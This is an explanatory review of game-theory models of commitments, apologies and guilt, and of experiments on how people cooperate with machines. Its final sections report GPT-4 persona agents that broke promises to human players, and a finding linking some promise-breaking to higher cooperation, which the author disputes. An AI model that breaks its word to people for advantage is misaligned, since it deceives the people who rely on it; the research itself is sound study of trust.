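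Real predictions are sometimes wrong, so it matters how confident a player must be before relying on one. In the model, confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance that a prediction is correct is proportional to it. If that chance equals the confidence, a player who acts on every prediction is right only half the time. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the player is right 90 per cent of the time when it relies on a prediction, but it proposes a commitment in 80 per cent of encounters. Han and colleagues found that an intermediate threshold works best. Players can use a lower one when predictions are more accurate or cooperation is worth more.

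The improvement over always proposing a commitment was greatest when arranging commitments is expensive or the penalty is low, the conditions in which commitments alone do badly. The improvement depends on how well players can judge each other's intentions, which the model takes as given. Two strangers playing a single round may have very little information for this.

### Who collects the penalty

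A false accepter has no reason to hand over δ unless forced. The models rest on the assumption that an institution makes it pay, which Han and colleagues state explicitly for their group game. If the institution succeeds with probability *p*, the proposer can expect to receive *p*δ, which must exceed *c* + 3ε/4. With ε = 0.25, a penalty of 4 is enough if the institution collects it at least 30 per cent of the time. A penalty of 2 requires nearly 60 per cent, and a penalty of 1 is too low even if it is always collected.

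Commitments achieve little without penalties or rewards. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) places players on a grid and requires a minimum number of them to accept an agreement before it takes effect. Without penalties or rewards, cooperation was about the same as in the ordinary game for every minimum except three.

Commitments can also fail when players are free to leave after accepting them. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players accept an agreement and then leave for a small guaranteed payoff. This made players more willing to accept, but most of them left, and cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as committing cost anything. Rewarding players who accepted and then cooperated restored cooperation. When the reward went to anyone who accepted and did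 not defect, some players accepted, left and collected it.

In Han's model, an institution has the same budget per player whether it rewards those who keep an agreement or fines those who break it. The budget has to exceed *c* for committed cooperators to do well. The two players also share the cost of arranging the agreement. With a budget of 2 points per player, fines work when that shared cost is at most 2, and rewards work when it is at most 6. Rewards do better because they also attract people who would otherwise refuse to commit, while fines don't affect them. Using part of the budget to pay people for agreeing to take part can also help, particularly alongside fines, but spending too much of it that way lets false accepters spread.

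The comparison assumes that a point of reward costs the institution as much as a point of fine. But when most players keep their word, the institution pays rewards in almost every encounter and rarely fines anyone. The players' fees may not cover those rewards. With an arrangement cost of 0.5, for example, each player pays in 0.25 and receives 2 for cooperating, so someone outside the game has to provide the rest.

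Whoever runs the institution also needs a reason to do the job. Other players could sanction enforcers who neglect it, but then somebody has to sanction those players in turn. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) proves that no such chain with a finite number of levels is evolutionarily stable. Nobody enforces the top level, so players can drop it without being sanctioned, which leaves the level below unenforced too. A norm that also requires people to enforce the norm itself avoids this, because it has no top level.

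Reputation can replace a collector of penalties if players can refuse agreements with people known to have broken them. *Words are not Wind* (2023) models public joint commitments. The most common strategy in the model was to choose partners carefully by reputation and to keep one's own agreements. Cooperation was frequent, but it declined somewhat when arranging an agreement reduced players' payoffs very little compared with the benefit of cooperating. This is a reason to doubt the single-round model's implication that a smaller reduction is always better. Like intention recognition, reputation fails against players who can return under a new name.

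The single-round model further assumes that everyone can see who defected. In practice the parties may disagree. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4, a proposer gains 2.75 points when its partner cheats and only 0.75 when its partner is honest, so it would profit from inventing or provoking a breach, though no strategy in the model does so. The model also assumes that a false accepter can always pay the penalty. A person may be unable to, and a software agent may own nothing that anyone could take.

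## Why an apology has to cost something

A penalty works well against cheats in a single round where nobody makes mistakes. In a longer match with noise, honest players also break agreements by mistake. If two players have promised to cooperate for as long as they meet, a single mistake by either one breaches the agreement. If the other then collects the penalty and leaves, both lose a partnership they wanted to keep. An apology can save the agreement, but players who defect deliberately can also apologize.

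Suppose again that Ana defects by accident while Ben cooperates, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. She gets 2 points and he loses 1. She then apologizes by paying him γ. If γ is 1, Ana ends the round with 1 point, the same as if she had cooperated. If γ is 2, Ben ends with 1 point, as if she had cooperated, and Ana ends with 0. So a payment of *c* cancels the gain from defecting, while a payment of *b* fully compensates the partner. The payment of *c* matters more in the models below, because their main problem is how to deter people who defect on purpose.

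### Apologies inside an agreement

In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, Han and colleagues gave the proposer from the commitment model a way to apologize. Before the first round, this committed apologizer proposes that both players cooperate throughout, and it pays ε once if the partner accepts. It intends to cooperate in every round, but if it defects by mistake against a cooperating partner, it pays the partner γ and the game continues. It expects the same in return. If the partner defects without paying γ, the partner owes the penalty δ and the game ends.

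Refusers turn the agreement down, as before. One type of defector accepts it, defects every round and pays γ each time to apologize and keep the relationship going. Another accepts and defects but never apologizes, so it pays no γ and loses its partner after the first defection. Han and colleagues call these two types "fake committers" and "fake apologizers". The population also contains unconditional cooperators, who accept the agreement and apologize for their mistakes.

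Their main example uses ε = 1, γ = 2 and δ = 2.5. Over ten rounds without noise, the players would earn:

| Partner | Committed apologizer earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Another committed apologizer** | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 9 | 10 |
| **Refuser** | 0 | 0 |
| **Defector who apologizes** | 9 | 0 |
| **Defector who never apologizes** | 0.5 | −0.5 |

When each apology transfers 2 points to the partner, a committed apologizer earns as much from someone who keeps defecting and apologizing as from an unconditional cooperator, because it loses 1 point by cooperating and gets 2 back. The defector gains 2 points a round and gives up 2, so it ends up with nothing.

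With noise, Han and colleagues derived one condition for each type of defector. Committed apologizers are risk-dominant if all three hold. The last column gives the thresholds for their example, with 5 per cent noise and ω = 0.9:

| Against | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusers** | ε < 2(*b* − *c*)(1 − 2α)/(1 − ω) | ε < 18 |
| **Defectors who apologize** | γ > *c* + 3ε(1 − ω)/[4(1 − 2α)] | γ > 1.08 |
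| **Defectors who never apologize** | δ > *a*₂γ + *a*₁ε + *a*₀ | δ > 2.15 |

In a single round, ε had to stay below 2 points for proposers to beat refusers. The limit is much higher here because one payment covers the whole match. The condition on γ is very similar to the single-round condition on the penalty, δ > *c* + 3ε/4, except that the arrangement cost is now spread over ten rounds. An apologizing defector saves *c* in every round and pays γ for it, so γ must be larger than *c*.

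The coefficients *a*₂, *a*₁ and *a*₀ in the condition on δ depend on the noise, the length of the match and the payoffs. In the example they are 0.05, 0.15 and 1.9. The threshold of 2.15 is probably too high, because the payoffs that Han and colleagues list for each pair of strategies imply a threshold of only about 0.77. Their formula for *a*₀ seems to count *c* twice, since it agrees with those payoffs if every *c* in it is halved. The error doesn't affect the simulated outcome, because the penalty of 2.5 in the example is above both thresholds.

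Han and colleagues then removed the commitment, which leaves an apologizer who pays no arrangement cost and whose partners face no penalty. They also added a cooperator who doesn't apologize for slips. The table shows the share of time that the population spent in each strategy:

| | With commitments | Without commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Apologizer** | 75% | 23% |
| **Defector who never apologizes** | 6% | 48% |
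| **Refuser** | 10% | 18% |
| **Defector who apologizes** | 5% | 8% |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 4% | 0% |
| **Cooperator who never apologizes** | – | 2% |

The poor result without commitments is surprising. An apologizer stops playing with anyone who defects and doesn't apologize, so it should resist such defectors about as well as tit-for-tat does. Over an average match, a defector who never apologizes gets only about 2 points against an apologizer, while two apologizers get 9.5 each.

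Without a penalty, the defector can spread because Han and colleagues compare strategies by what they earn per round, and they divide the payoffs from a broken relationship by about 1.8 rounds instead of ten. The defector then scores 1.05 points a round and the apologizers 0.95. Dividing this way makes sense if a defector who loses one partner can find another immediately. If the defector has to sit out the rest of the match, apologizers are risk-dominant against it without any penalty. Han and colleagues report that their results also hold if the two keep playing and defect until the match ends, but the defector would then total about 2.5 points over ten rounds, far less than the apologizers. The penalty therefore matters most where partners are easy to replace.

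Han and colleagues also conclude that apologizers without commitments can resist these defectors only if *b* is more than six times *c*. If *c* is counted only once, *b* has to be more than three times *c*.

They found that the best value of the apology cost γ is much higher with commitments than without, and that it keeps rising as cooperation becomes more valuable. They summarize this as "commitments bring about sincerity". A high γ does little harm between honest players, because they pay it to each other and make mistakes equally often, so each receives about as much as it pays. A defector who apologizes pays in nearly every round and receives almost nothing. Without a commitment, partners can keep the apologizer's payments and pay nothing for their own defections, so raising γ beyond a certain point makes apologizers less common.

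Committed apologizers also did better than tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift at every noise level up to 0.2, even though these other strategies could free-ride on agreements. The other strategies accepted agreements and apologized for slips, but never proposed agreements themselves.

### Revenge after a broken agreement

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) lets players keep playing together after an agreement fails, and first studies the game without apologies. If a player defects under the agreement, deliberately or not, the defector loses δ and the agreement ends. Each player then follows a fallback rule for the remaining rounds: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or the reverse of tit-for-tat. Players follow the same rule if they never reach an agreement. In the main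 simulations, *b*/*c* was 2, ε was 0.25, δ was 4 and the average match again lasted ten rounds.

Without apologies, noise can end an agreement even when both players are honest. At noise rate α, an agreement survives a round only if neither player slips, which has probability (1 − α)². With 1 per cent noise, it lasts about 8.5 of the ten rounds on average. With 10 per cent noise, it lasts only 3.7, so the players follow the fallback rule for most of the match.

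The most successful players proposed an agreement, cooperated while it lasted, and defected for the rest of the match once it ended. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge. Cooperation was still higher with these players than without commitments, and it reached about 60 per cent when players kept playing both after a refusal and after a breach.

Revenge also withstood noise better than walking away did. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that when everyone had to stop after a refusal or a breach, cooperative proposers dominated the population 36 per cent of the time at a noise level of 0.001, but only 11 per cent at 0.1. When everyone kept playing, proposers who took revenge dominated it 28 per cent of the time at the lower noise level and 38 per cent at the higher one.

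"Revenge" is a loose name for this strategy, because a player using it also defects after its own mistakes and against anyone it has no agreement with. Three of the four fallback rules start by cooperating, so some of the strategy's success probably comes from exploiting partners who are willing to cooperate again. Without commitments, tit-for-tat was the most important strategy at low noise. Commitments weaken the case for tit-for-tat, probably because willing cooperators are already in an agreement, so the players outside one are more likely to be defectors.

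### How much an apology should cost

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let players apologize by paying γ. The partner forgives whenever it receives an apology, and the agreement continues.

Accepting an apology that costs nothing is the same as forgiving without an apology. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that forgiving this way made little difference to whether proposers could beat defectors. Players who forgave did better than those who didn't only when cooperation was valuable enough. If play continued after a breach, the benefit of cooperation (*b*) had to be at least three times its cost (*c*).

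When players have to accept apologies and γ is above zero but below *c*, defectors who apologize take over. Some of them even propose the agreements they later break. Cooperation then falls below the level that revenge achieves without apologies.

Cooperative proposers who apologize and forgive become the most successful strategy once γ reaches about *c*. Without noise, γ must exceed *c* for them to be risk-dominant against defectors who propose agreements and apologize. Against defectors who only accept agreements, it must exceed *c* + 3ε/4, which is 1.19 in this example if the whole arrangement cost is counted in a single round and 1.02 if it is spread over ten.

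Apologizers did best when the cost of an apology, γ, was between *c* and the penalty δ. They stayed ahead when γ was somewhat higher than δ, but with 10 per cent noise, revenge became the better strategy again once γ reached about 7.

Apologies that cost too much fail because an honest player who slips can instead pay the penalty, δ, and let the agreement end. An apologizer matched with such a player pays the apology cost, γ, for its own slips and receives δ for its partner's. It therefore pays less than it receives for a slip if γ is below δ, and more if γ is above δ. The end of the agreement hurts both players equally, so it doesn't offset this difference.

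Apologizers can bear some of this disadvantage because they do well with each other. With 10 per cent noise, two apologizers earn about 9 points each over a match, before the arrangement cost, while two players who take revenge earn about 4 each. If these two strategies were the only ones, apologizers would remain risk-dominant until γ reached about 8.8. The limit was lower in the full simulation, which also included other strategies.

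An apology can be worth making even when it takes more points than the penalty, because it allows cooperation to continue. If an apology takes five points (γ = 5) and the penalty is four (δ = 4), a player who slips early loses one extra point by apologizing but keeps several rounds of cooperation. Apologizing makes little sense near the end of a match, when few rounds remain, but players in the model can't act on this because they never know which round will be the last.

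In another version, players chose how much to offer and how much to demand before forgiving. Demanding more than one would offer was always a bad strategy, because two players who did so each received less than they demanded, and every slip ended their agreement. Successful players offered about the same range of amounts as before. They settled on particular amounts more consistently when noise was high, and apologies mattered less when the benefit of cooperating was small. Occasional mistakes in apologizing and forgiving didn't change the general pattern.

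In these models, players forgive automatically, so an apology must cost enough to make repeated defection unprofitable. The partner only needs to know that the payment has arrived. Experiments with people also suggest that costlier apologies are more convincing, but the models' lower limit on cost doesn't depend on that effect.

### Guilt as a cost

An apology can also leave its sender worse off without compensating the partner. People who feel guilty often accept punishment or even punish themselves, which looks like a disadvantage if selection favours those with the highest payoffs. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models when this behaviour might be an advantage.

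The prisoner's dilemma in this model is the donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, plus 1 point for each player in every round. Guilt-prone players cooperate until their partner defects, then defect for the rest of the match unless the partner apologizes. They also apologize for their own accidental defections. Fakers always defect and always apologize, but their apologies work only with probability *p*. The other players are unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and, in some runs, "grim triggers", who never forgive a defection.

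An honest apology is worth much more to its sender than a false one. In a match that lasts 20 rounds on average, a guilt-prone player who makes a mistake can expect 19 more rounds, and earns one more point in each if the partner forgives. A player who fakes apologies gains 2 points from one more round of exploitation and then has to apologize again. Both players may lose the same number of points per apology, but the guilt-prone player rarely has to apologize.

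The necessary cost depends on how easily fakers deceive their partners. If their apologies always work, a faker earns 1 point more per round than a guilt-prone player, minus the cost of apologizing, so an apology must cost more than 1 point, which is again *c*. If one false apology in twenty fails, the partner eventually stops cooperating for good. A rough calculation for 20 rounds suggests that an apology costing less than a tenth of a point is then enough to keep a few fakers from invading.

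A population that starts with many fakers needs a higher cost. Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated populations with different starting mixtures and counted how often guilt-prone players took over. The best of the costs they tried was 0.4 points with *p* at 0.95 and 0.2 points with *p* at 0.9. When *p* was lower, so that fakers failed more often, any cost made guilt-prone players less likely to take over. Guilt-prone players did better when only the fakers bore the cost, as might happen if people demand more from someone whose remorse looks doubtful.

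The optimal apology cost is below *c* in this model because partners can detect some of the fakers. Nobody receives what the apologizer gives up, so each apology also reduces the combined payoff of an honest pair. This gives more reason to keep the cost low than in the commitment models, where the partner receives what the apologizer loses.

Even under good conditions, guilt-prone players don't always win, because a population of unconditional defectors can resist them. The outcome therefore depends on the starting mix of strategies. Adding grim triggers helped guilt-prone players when apologizing lowered a player's payoff only slightly, because grim triggers hurt defectors and fakers most. When apologizing lowered it a lot, the grim triggers won more often themselves. Guilt-prone players also have to both apologize and forgive, which Rosenstock and O'Connor compare to a secret handshake.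 They don't explain how the two habits came to go together.

These models describe behaviour and reveal little about feelings. O'Connor (2019) points out in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* that selection acts on what an organism does, so any psychological trait that produces the right behaviour would be enough. To conclude that guilt evolved for this purpose, researchers also need evidence that guilt is what makes people apologize. A programmer can write the penalty into a software agent without that evidence.

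### Software agents that penalize themselves

In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) simulated agents of this kind as simple programs with fixed strategies, not language models. The agents played the donation game with each other for ten rounds. A guilty agent deducts γ from its own payoff after defecting, and the agents of most interest then switch to cooperation. In the earlier guilt model described in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, relieving guilt also lowered an agent's payoff, and an apology didn't have to benefit the injured player.

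Cimpeanu and colleagues compared two forms of guilt. An agent with non-social guilt defects in the first round, then loses γ from its payoff and cooperates from then on, whatever its partner does. An agent with social guilt also defects first, but it loses a further γₛ by checking whether its partner feels guilty too. If the partner does, the agent loses γ and starts cooperating. If not, it feels no guilt and keeps defecting. The other four strategies were unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection without guilt, and two kinds of defector that feel guilt but never change their behaviour.

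With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, social guilt is risk-dominant against all three kinds of persistent defector when

γ > 1 + γₛ/9 and γ + 11γₛ < 9.

If checking doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, γ can lie anywhere between 1 and 9. The lower limit is again *c*, the amount a defector saves in each round. A defector that feels guilty without reforming loses γ in every round, so it does worse than a reformed agent only if γ exceeds *c*. There is an upper limit because two agents with social guilt each lose γ once before they start cooperating. If that loss uses up the gains from the other nine rounds, they do no better than if they had defected throughout. Checking can reduce the payoff by at most about 0.72 points, because an agent facing an unrepentant defector has to check in every round.

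Even when these conditions are met, social guilt doesn't permanently dominate the population. Checking lowers an agent's payoff, and agents with non-social guilt don't check, so they can replace agents with social guilt. Unconditional defectors then exploit the agents with non-social guilt and take over, after which social guilt can return, much as tit-for-tat does.

When every agent could meet every other, non-social guilt didn't survive, and social guilt was most common when γ was close to *c* and the cost of checking was low. At higher values of γ, unconditional cooperators, who have nothing to feel guilty about, could replace the guilt-prone agents, and defectors then replaced the cooperators.

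Guilt did better when agents played only with their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a grid, where each agent played with its four neighbours and could copy their strategies. With *b* = 2 and a checking cost of 0 or 0.1, social guilt dominated when γ was between about 1 and 8. Agents with the same strategy formed clusters, so guilty agents mostly met others who would also reform. On networks where a few agents had many connections, even non-social guilt became common once *b* was 4. But some of the cooperation comes from the network itself, because clusters also protect cooperators who feel no guilt.

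Rosenstock, who did not take part in this study, cautioned in Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* that simulations rely on many assumptions, so a single study cannot support strong conclusions. She still thought this one was useful for exploring where guilt can and cannot last. The simulations start with guilty agents already present, so they show whether guilt can spread but not how it would first appear.

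Some of the model's assumptions favour guilt. None of the six strategies displays guilt without bearing its cost, so the model leaves out the fakers that caused most of the trouble in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model. An agent that bears the cost of checking its partner's guilt always gets the right answer. The model also has no noise, so every defection is deliberate, including the first move of the agents that later reform. Their guilt therefore never has to restore cooperation after an accidental defection.

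Rosenstock also questioned what, other than real money, could count as a verifiable cost for an AI, and said of a present-day chatbot that "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". Deducting points from a simulated agent reduces its chance of being copied, but a deduction that a deployed agent reports about itself may have no such effect, and its partner usually can't check. If the partner also can't tell sincere remorse from false, *p* is close to 1 in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, and the apology has to cost the agent itself about as much as it saves by defecting.

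## How people respond to promises from people and from machines

People respond to promises that carry no penalty for being broken, and many keep their own, although the models predict that such promises have no effect in a single round. David Sally reviewed more than a hundred experiments in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) and found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by over 45 percentage points in single-round games. When people played repeatedly and could talk before each round, the increase was about 40 points.

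Daniel Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation. The average effect was 1.01 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. The lower figure is probably the better guide to AI agents, which mostly communicate in writing, although the participants in these studies were writing to other people.

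### Why people keep promises to each other

Talking could increase cooperation by reassuring both sides, making strangers feel like a group, or getting people to make promises they then want to keep. An experiment by Norbert Kerr and Cynthia Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) suggested that promises were the reason. That finding does not explain why people keep promises when they would gain by breaking them.

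In *Promises and Partnership*, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) used a trust game to study promises between people. Suppose Ana can end the game at once, with $5 for each player, or trust Ben. If she trusts him, Ben can either cheat, which gives him $14 and her nothing, or cooperate, which gives him $10 and her a five-in-six chance of $12. If Ana ends up with nothing, she can't tell whether Ben cheated or she was unlucky. Without messages, 44 per cent of the players in Ben's position chose to cooperate. When they could first write to their partner, 67 per cent cooperated, and the share of partners who trusted them rose from 56 to 74 per cent.

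Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the effect of promises to guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike falling short of what they believe others expect from them. On this account, a promise works by raising the partner's expectations. Suppose Ben gains $4 by cheating Ana, who gets $10 on average if he cooperates and nothing if he cheats. Each dollar of her disappointment bothers him as much as losing 60 cents. If he thinks she sees a 50 per cent chance that he will cooperate, he believes she expects $5. Cheating would then make him feel as bad as losing $3, which is less than his gain, so he cheats. If a promise has raised her estimate to 80 per cent, he believes she expects $8. His guilt would then equal a loss of $4.80, so he cooperates.

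In the experiment, players who thought their partner expected more of them cooperated more often. But this may be because people who already plan to cooperate assume that others expect it. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) tested this by telling players what their partners had actually expected, and found almost no relation between those expectations and cooperation.

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Christoph Vanberg, 2008) separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the partner's expectations. Two people chatted before either knew who would make the decision. Vanberg then picked the decision-makers at random and gave half of them a new partner. The reassigned decision-makers knew about the switch and could read what their new partner had been promised. The new partners didn't know, so they expected just as much as the old ones.

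People seem to care about keeping their own word, beyond any wish to meet expectations. Decision-makers who had made a promise cooperated about 73 per cent of the time with their original partner, but only about 54 per cent of the time when switched to a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else. If people kept promises only to avoid disappointing someone, the switch shouldn't have mattered.

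A partner's expectations affect how people act on their promises. In *Promises and Expectations*, Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) changed how much a partner could expect by varying the chance that the promiser would be able to deliver. Promisers cooperated more when their partner had more reason to rely on them. Ederer and Stremitzer proposed that people worry about disappointing a partner mainly when they have made that partner a promise.

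For either explanation to apply, Ben must believe that he gave his word to somebody, or that somebody will be disappointed. It isn't obvious that a machine counts as somebody.

### The machine penalty

People cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. It is difficult to measure because a machine may also play differently from a person. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that varied separately what the partner was and what participants believed about it. In it, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a learning program, and about half of them received false information about which it was.

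Participants cooperated slightly more often with the program (46 per cent of the time) than with other people (41 per cent), mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game. But participants who thought they were playing a machine cooperated about 10 percentage points less, whether or not they were right, so disclosing that the program was a machine removed its advantage.

The difference in cooperation was not significant in the first round. By the second, participants cooperated less with a supposed machine regardless of what it had done in the first, and the gap remained after fifty rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as though it were human, but this made essentially no difference.

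In *Algorithm Exploitation*, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that participants cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human one, even though they expected both to be equally cooperative. They also felt less guilty about exploiting the AI. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, conclude from such findings that responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate are separate parts of cooperation. A machine can play a cooperative strategy well and people can still feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

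A much larger body of evidence fits this distinction. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a person or a machine that performed equally well. They measured differences with *g*, which is nearly the same as *d*:

| What the studies measured | Difference with machines (*g*) |
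|---|---|
| **Helping or giving, as in sharing money** | −0.65 |
| **Moral behaviour and feelings, including guilt** | −0.38 |
| **Strategic choices in economic games** | −0.09 (not significant) |
| **Willingness to rely on the partner** | −0.02 (not significant) |

In the meta-analysis, people were as willing to rely on machines as on other people, but less willing to help machines. These two results come from only nine and eight studies, respectively. All the studies in the meta-analysis appeared before 2025, so many of the machines were much simpler than current agents. People's strategic choices differed only slightly between machine and human partners, which is another reason not to assume that people always cooperate less with machines.

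Studies may disagree partly because they differ in who loses when somebody exploits a machine. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, some experiments pay the machine's earnings to a real person, while others pay them to nobody or don't tell participants what happens to them. When nobody receives the earnings, a participant who defects against the machine hasn't made anyone poorer and so has little reason to feel guilty.

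### When the penalty disappears

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, looked for ways to remove the penalty. Nearly 2,000 people played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds, with the pot multiplied by 1.6. Every player was human, but in some groups the researchers told all the players that their three partners were machines. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what people believed. The table shows how many more tokens people contributed per round when they thought their partners were human:

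| What players could do after each round | Gap in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| **See only the group's total** | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| **See each player's contribution** | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| **Also reward other players** | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| **Also punish other players** | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| **Also reward or punish** | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions in groups with supposed humans and in groups with supposed machines, so neither alone closed the gap between the two. Having both closed it by raising contributions to supposed machines a further 1.8 tokens, compared with having only one, without further raising contributions to supposed humans.

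Makovi and colleagues suggest a reason, which they found only after looking at the data. When players could give rewards but not punishments, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if to test whether the rewards would continue. People with supposedly human partners didn't do this. The possibility of punishment seems to have prevented it, even though players punished each other only 2 to 4 per cent of the times they could.

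When people cannot be penalized, they may test how much they can get away with if their partner is a machine. A penalty might therefore do more to keep people honest with machines than with each other. This has some bearing on promises, although no one in this experiment made one.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, found no machine penalty. They put 236 people into groups of three and added a simple program to each group as a fourth player. Some groups believed the fourth player was human, and others knew it was an AI. Over ten rounds, players chose how many of 100 tokens to contribute and saw only the group's total. Average contributions in the two conditions differed by 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5. People's beliefs about the fourth player also didn't significantly affect their behavior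 in a later prisoner's dilemma.

The program, which was the fourth player, contributed everything in some groups, nothing in others, and the group's previous average in the rest. These differences had no significant effect on what people contributed. This makes the result less surprising, because players who hardly reacted to the program's contributions would have had little reason to react to what it was called.

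The results of the two experiments are also consistent where they overlap. Makovi and colleagues ran some groups in which players believed that only one or two of their partners were machines, and contributions there were no lower than in groups that seemed entirely human. In a public goods game, a player who holds back tokens deprives everyone in the group, so nobody can exploit the machine without also exploiting the people. The machine may therefore benefit from the consideration that players show the other people.

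However, sharing a group with other people can't be the whole explanation. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) used a prisoner's dilemma and, according to Mutzner and colleagues, also found no significant difference in cooperation between human and AI partners. Labelling an AI partner as male or female did change how people treated it, much as it did with a human partner.

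### Emotional displays

A machine can also signal its intentions without making a promise. According to a summary in Research Outreach, Celso de Melo and Kazunori Terada reason that people feel less emotion when they deal with machines and tend to treat them as an out-group, so signs of shared group membership or friendly intent might help.

In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (De Melo and Terada, 2019), people in the United States and Japan played a prisoner's dilemma with partners who appeared as virtual faces, and learned whether each partner was a person or a machine. By default, participants cooperated less with machines. The gap shrank when the face seemed to come from the participant's own culture. When the face seemed to come from the other culture, participants cooperated less with a machine that smiled after exploiting them, but they cooperated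 as much with a machine that smiled after mutual cooperation as they did with people.

By contrast, Te-Yi Hsieh and Emily Cross (2022) found that negative emotional displays by robots didn't change how cooperative people were towards them in a prisoner's dilemma. In de Melo and Terada's experiment, the timing of the smile showed which outcome the machine seemed to prefer, and this information may matter more than whether the machine appears to have feelings.

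A programmed smile is weak evidence that a machine will cooperate, just like a promise that a cheater can make as easily as anyone else. A person may find it hard to look pleased at the right moment and then cheat, but a designer can give a defecting machine whatever expression works best. The experiments show how people react to these displays, but they don't show whether people would keep reacting that way after meeting machines that use them dishonestly.

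### Three personas that could negotiate

Most of the machines in these experiments could not discuss what to do, but *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) used agents that could. Its participants were 1,152 students at five Chinese universities. Half knew whether they were playing with people or machines, and the rest knew only that a partner could be either.

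Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time. Before they chose, the student and the partner sent each other two messages. Each got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other got 10.

The agents ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and differed only in a short description of their character. The cooperative persona was described as caring about both players' payoffs, the selfish one as caring only about its own, and the fair one as caring about both, but somewhat more about its own. None of the agents had instructions on whether to cooperate or keep promises. Each student met agents with only one persona.

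The table compares how often students cooperated with each persona and with other students, when they knew what they were playing with:

| Persona | Students' cooperation, compared with human partners | The agent's promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair** | No significant difference (*d* = −0.11) | Broke some |
| **Cooperative** | Lower (*d* = 0.52) | Kept them consistently |
| **Selfish** | Lower (*d* = 0.97) | Broke many |

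The pattern was the same among students who didn't know whether their partners were human, so disclosure didn't stop the fair agents from doing about as well as people. But with about 144 students in each group, the data are also consistent with a machine penalty of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

It makes sense that students defected against selfish agents, which usually defected themselves. It is harder to explain why they defected more against agents that always cooperated than against fair ones, since defecting gained a student only 10 points against a cooperator, compared with 30 against a defector.

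Wang and colleagues paid students for correctly guessing how often others in the same situation had cooperated. Guesses were highest for the fair persona, even higher than for human partners. For the cooperative persona, some students expected others to return the agents' cooperation, while some expected others to exploit it. These guesses predicted a student's own cooperation better than anything else in the survey. But because students guessed after playing, those who had defected may have preferred to think that everyone did.

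The students more often made agreements to cooperate with fair agents than with each other, but they generally broke their promises more often when the partner was an agent. Among agents, they were most likely to keep promises to fair ones. The similar overall rates of cooperation may therefore hide a difference, if people made more agreements with fair agents but kept a smaller share of them.

### Does breaking a few promises help?

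Wang and colleagues also plotted each student's cooperation against how often the agents that student met had broken promises. As promise-breaking increased, cooperation rose, then fell, then levelled off at a low rate. Based on the coefficients they report, cooperation peaked when agents broke about 18 per cent of their promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond well to an agent that, like people themselves, is willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't. Experts who read the fair agents' reasoning attributed most of those agents' broken promises to a fear of being exploited or a dislike of unequal outcomes.

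This doesn't show that an agent can gain cooperation by breaking promises. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned students to a persona, so the persona did cause the difference in cooperation, but they didn't assign a rate of promise-breaking. Cooperative agents hardly ever broke promises, fair agents sometimes did and selfish agents often did, so the curve largely compares three groups of agents that also differed in what they wrote and how they played. Any of those differences could explain why students cooperated most with the fair agents.

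A direct effect is even less likely because students never met the same agent twice, so discovering a broken promise could only change what a student expected of the next agent. Learning that machines sometimes lie seems unlikely, by itself, to make someone more willing to trust one. Students may instead have learned that these machines were not easy to exploit.

Meeting several defectors might also have made an agent more likely to break its next promise, because each agent reviewed its earlier rounds before choosing. To test whether broken promises matter, researchers would have to keep the fair persona's messages the same and randomly vary how often it kept its word.

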